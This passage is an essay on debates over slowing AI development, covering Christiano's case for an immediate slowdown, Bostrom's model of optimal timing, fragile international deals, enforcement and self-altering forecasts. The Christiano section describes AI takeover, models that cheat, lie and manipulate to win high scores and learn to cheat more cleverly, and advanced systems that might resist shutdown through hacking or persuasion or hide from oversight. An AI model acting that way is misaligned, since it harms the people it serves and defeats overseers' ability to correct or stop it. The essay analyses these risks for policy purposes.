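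New weapons, such as engineered viruses, will probably become a problem before superintelligence can help. The chance to agree on rules for sharing the resources of space could also close early. Countries may agree to share while none of them knows who will get there first, but the country that pulls ahead will have little reason to. Finding a cure for a rare disease can wait for better AI because waiting does not make the cure harder to find, though the delay would harm people who have the disease.

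Leaving a problem to AI also requires AI that is good at that kind of problem. One reader complained that Plan A assumes a superintelligence will automatically be good at philosophy, although people would rely on its philosophical judgment to decide what counts as slavery or torture. An author agreed that this was a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

So the delay is most useful if governments spend its first years on containment, inspectors and agreements about power. People who think nearly everything can be left for AI to do later will want a shorter delay than people who share MacAskill and Moorhouse's worries.

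### Christiano's case for slowing down now

In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano argued for an immediate slowdown. He led safety work at the American government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself.

He thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk even within 6 to 12 months. He defines a takeover as AI systems being in charge of what happens on Earth, as people are now, with nobody able to stop them. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He calls any such number a subjective opinion because there are no similar events to count.

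He worries most that today's training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He argues that the July attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take full control.

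Christiano would probably slow AI development now, until companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management they need to slow it later, when doing so will matter more. His proposals range from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination.

He also warns that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds, because advanced systems might resist through hacking, persuasion, robots or new weapons. Even without such resistance, a company that relies on AI to defend its computers and monitor its other AI systems can't switch everything off without becoming vulnerable. OpenAI needed weeks to act on warning signs from agents that were only trying to pass a test, so it would probably do worse against agents that were trying to hide.

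A slowdown now could still use up political support before the most dangerous models exist. But Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, that the models were too weak to teach researchers much, has less force today.

### Bostrom's argument about lives lost

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, in this case from ordinary ageing and disease. Bostrom's reply to people who think superintelligence would kill everyone is that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

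Bostrom asks which arrival date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today. His models account for the possibilities that safety research progresses over time, that people may prefer benefits sooner, that life could become much better, and that each extra year of life may add less value than the one before. He finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people makes the best date earlier still.

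A simplified model, with invented numbers rather than his, shows why. Let *m* be a person's chance of dying in any given year and *p* the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. If it succeeds, the person gains a very long life worth *V*. Ignoring the comparatively few years lived beforehand, building it after *t* years is worth

(1 − *m*)ᵗ × (1 − *p*) × *V*.

Waiting one more year is worthwhile if it lowers *p* by more than about *m* × (1 − *p*). If *m* is 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure, and *p* is 20%, the extra year has to lower the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

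The table applies the model to a ten-year delay. For simplicity, the model keeps the yearly risk of death constant. A 5% risk is roughly that of someone aged 80.

| Risk of catastrophe without the delay | Risk the delay must achieve if *m* is 0.75% | Risk the delay must achieve if *m* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 46% | Below 16% |
| 20% | Below 14% | Impossible |
| 5% | Impossible | Impossible |

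Someone who accepts Christiano's 50% estimate and counts a takeover as death should therefore welcome a ten-year delay, even if it lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should reject the delay, because more than 7% of people would die while waiting. An 80-year-old has much more reason to hurry than the average person. Much of the disagreement about delay is about how dangerous superintelligence is and how much safer each year of delay would make it.

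Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people who do not exist yet. In the forum version, he warns that other important factors would also affect the best date overall, including reducing existential risk for its own sake. If future generations count, extinction is a far greater loss than a decade of avoidable deaths, and waiting looks much better. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

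Alexander instead replies that people would receive many of the benefits before superintelligence exists. In Plan A, genius-level AI cures cancer by 2035 and the economy more than doubles in some years. If he is right, *m* falls during the delay, and waiting does less harm. But the cures depend on AI that people can both contain and use very widely, which nobody has yet shown to be possible.

For many of the parameter values he tried, Bostrom finds it best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Plan A is similar, but it slows down earlier and pauses for longer. Christiano wants preparations now so that a later stop will work. A late pause also needs those preparations, and Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

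### A deal that collapses

"AI 2040" proposes a delay of about ten years, rather than fifty, largely on the expectation that any deal will eventually fail. America's main nuclear arms treaties with Russia lasted about thirty years, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two. If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 57% chance of surviving the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only an 8% chance of surviving fifty. With a yearly risk of 2%, the chances of survival are 80% and 36%.

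*AI 2040* discusses this problem in a supplement called *Deal Decline*. It also compares Plan A with Plan S, a long and complete stop, which it says could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. If the race has to start again, *AI 2040* favors an early restart in good conditions over a later one in the middle of a crisis. It is still sympathetic to Plan S, and recommends it to anyone who thinks the deal would be stable and that more capable AI would add little to safety research in its early years.

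Tom Davidson objects that Plan A gathers "dry tinder". While the deal lasts, countries build huge numbers of chips that they agree not to use for the most dangerous research. If the deal failed and the chips survived, everyone could use them for that research at once, and the new race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. The original plan relies on the countries destroying the chips in time. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests a version that addresses this objection by limiting chips more than algorithms, and acknowledges that this version would be easier to enforce.

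They might also destroy them for the wrong reasons. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a detailed critique, its author writes that radar can detect a nuclear missile, but only a panel of quarrelling experts could determine whether a rival was close to superintelligence. A country that depended less on AI might even start the destruction deliberately, because its rival would lose more.

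Some critics would go further than Plan S and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. One of them estimates that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, so the collapse of the deal would be much less alarming. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which would give its owner little advantage in a world full of data centres, might give a large one in a world that had given them up.

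### Rivals who do not stop

China could sign the deal and keep a secret project running. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the 1.5% of chips that inspectors could not trace, its secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It estimates that such a project would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. The danger grows every year, which is another reason to finish by about 2040.

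A reader replied that China might cheat even with poor odds, since slowing America could be a goal in itself. That is possible, but China's own companies would have to slow down too. A small team might also find a radically better design. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that such breakthroughs seem to have been rare with little computing power, which is somewhat reassuring over ten years but much less so over fifty.

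China may also refuse to sign. *AI 2040* predicts that China will want a deal because it is behind and would otherwise lose the race. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. This problem is harder than inspection, because better monitoring does not settle which country should be ahead. Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that Washington is currently the bigger obstacle.

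### Who would control the enforcers

Plan A aims to spread power among many companies and countries, but it requires governments to be able to see almost everything AI does. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that inspectors would read data directly from the cables in data centres. Worldwide, computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips could serve customers with a firm promise to store nothing, a further 100 million with a partial promise, and 100 billion with no promise. If the world built up to these limits, about one millionth of AI computing power would carry the firm promise. By then people would be using AI to run businesses and political campaigns, so governments could spy on nearly everyone.

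An author replied that privacy would be in even more danger without Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would know less about it. He added that the plan would still work with much more private computing. These are good replies to people who prefer an unregulated race. But he conceded that Plan S might be less frightening for privacy, and that the two governments could start with Plan A and then drop its protections.

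The essay also objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI might keep learning while it works. American officials want to ban the method and Chinese officials do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The scenario's author replied that muddling through with full information is better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better structure. That may be true once the deal exists, but a government will be reluctant to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two countries will settle disputes.

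### Forecasts that change their own outcome

If a forecast of early superintelligence persuades governments to adopt something like Plan A, superintelligence will not arrive early and the forecast will look wrong. Similarly, if an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse within a year and the council repairs it, the bridge will stay up and some people will think the warning was exaggerated.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if nobody slows it down, and 10% if governments do. Suppose also that alarming forecasts make governments act, so that publishing a figure of 60% creates a 60% chance of a slowdown. The chance of arrival is then

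0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%,

which is half the published figure. One figure would still be accurate after governments had reacted to it. If we call it *f*, it must satisfy

*f* = *f* × 0.1 + (1 − *f*) × 0.6,

so *f* is 0.4, or 40%. But 40% is a poor guide for a government that is deciding whether to act, because if it takes comfort from the number and does nothing, the chance is 60%.

Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate figure for each policy. The AI Futures Project, for example, puts superintelligence in 2030 without the deal and in 2040 with it. Christiano gives even odds for development at full speed and hopes for much better odds if people are careful.

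After a slowdown, nobody can check directly what would have happened without one. Forecasters can make predictions that people can test before the slowdown, such as how much AI will speed up research at a particular company over the next six months. If those predictions were accurate, critics will find it harder to dismiss the same forecasters' predictions for later dates as a false alarm.

A forecast can also bring forward the arrival of superintelligence. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and a politician told that superintelligence may be a year or two away could decide to slow down or to make sure his own country gets there first. Investors may fund more data centres in response to the same forecast. A forecast labelled "no slowdown" should therefore also state how much spending it assumes, because if the race speeds up in response, superintelligence would arrive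 earlier than even that forecast predicts.
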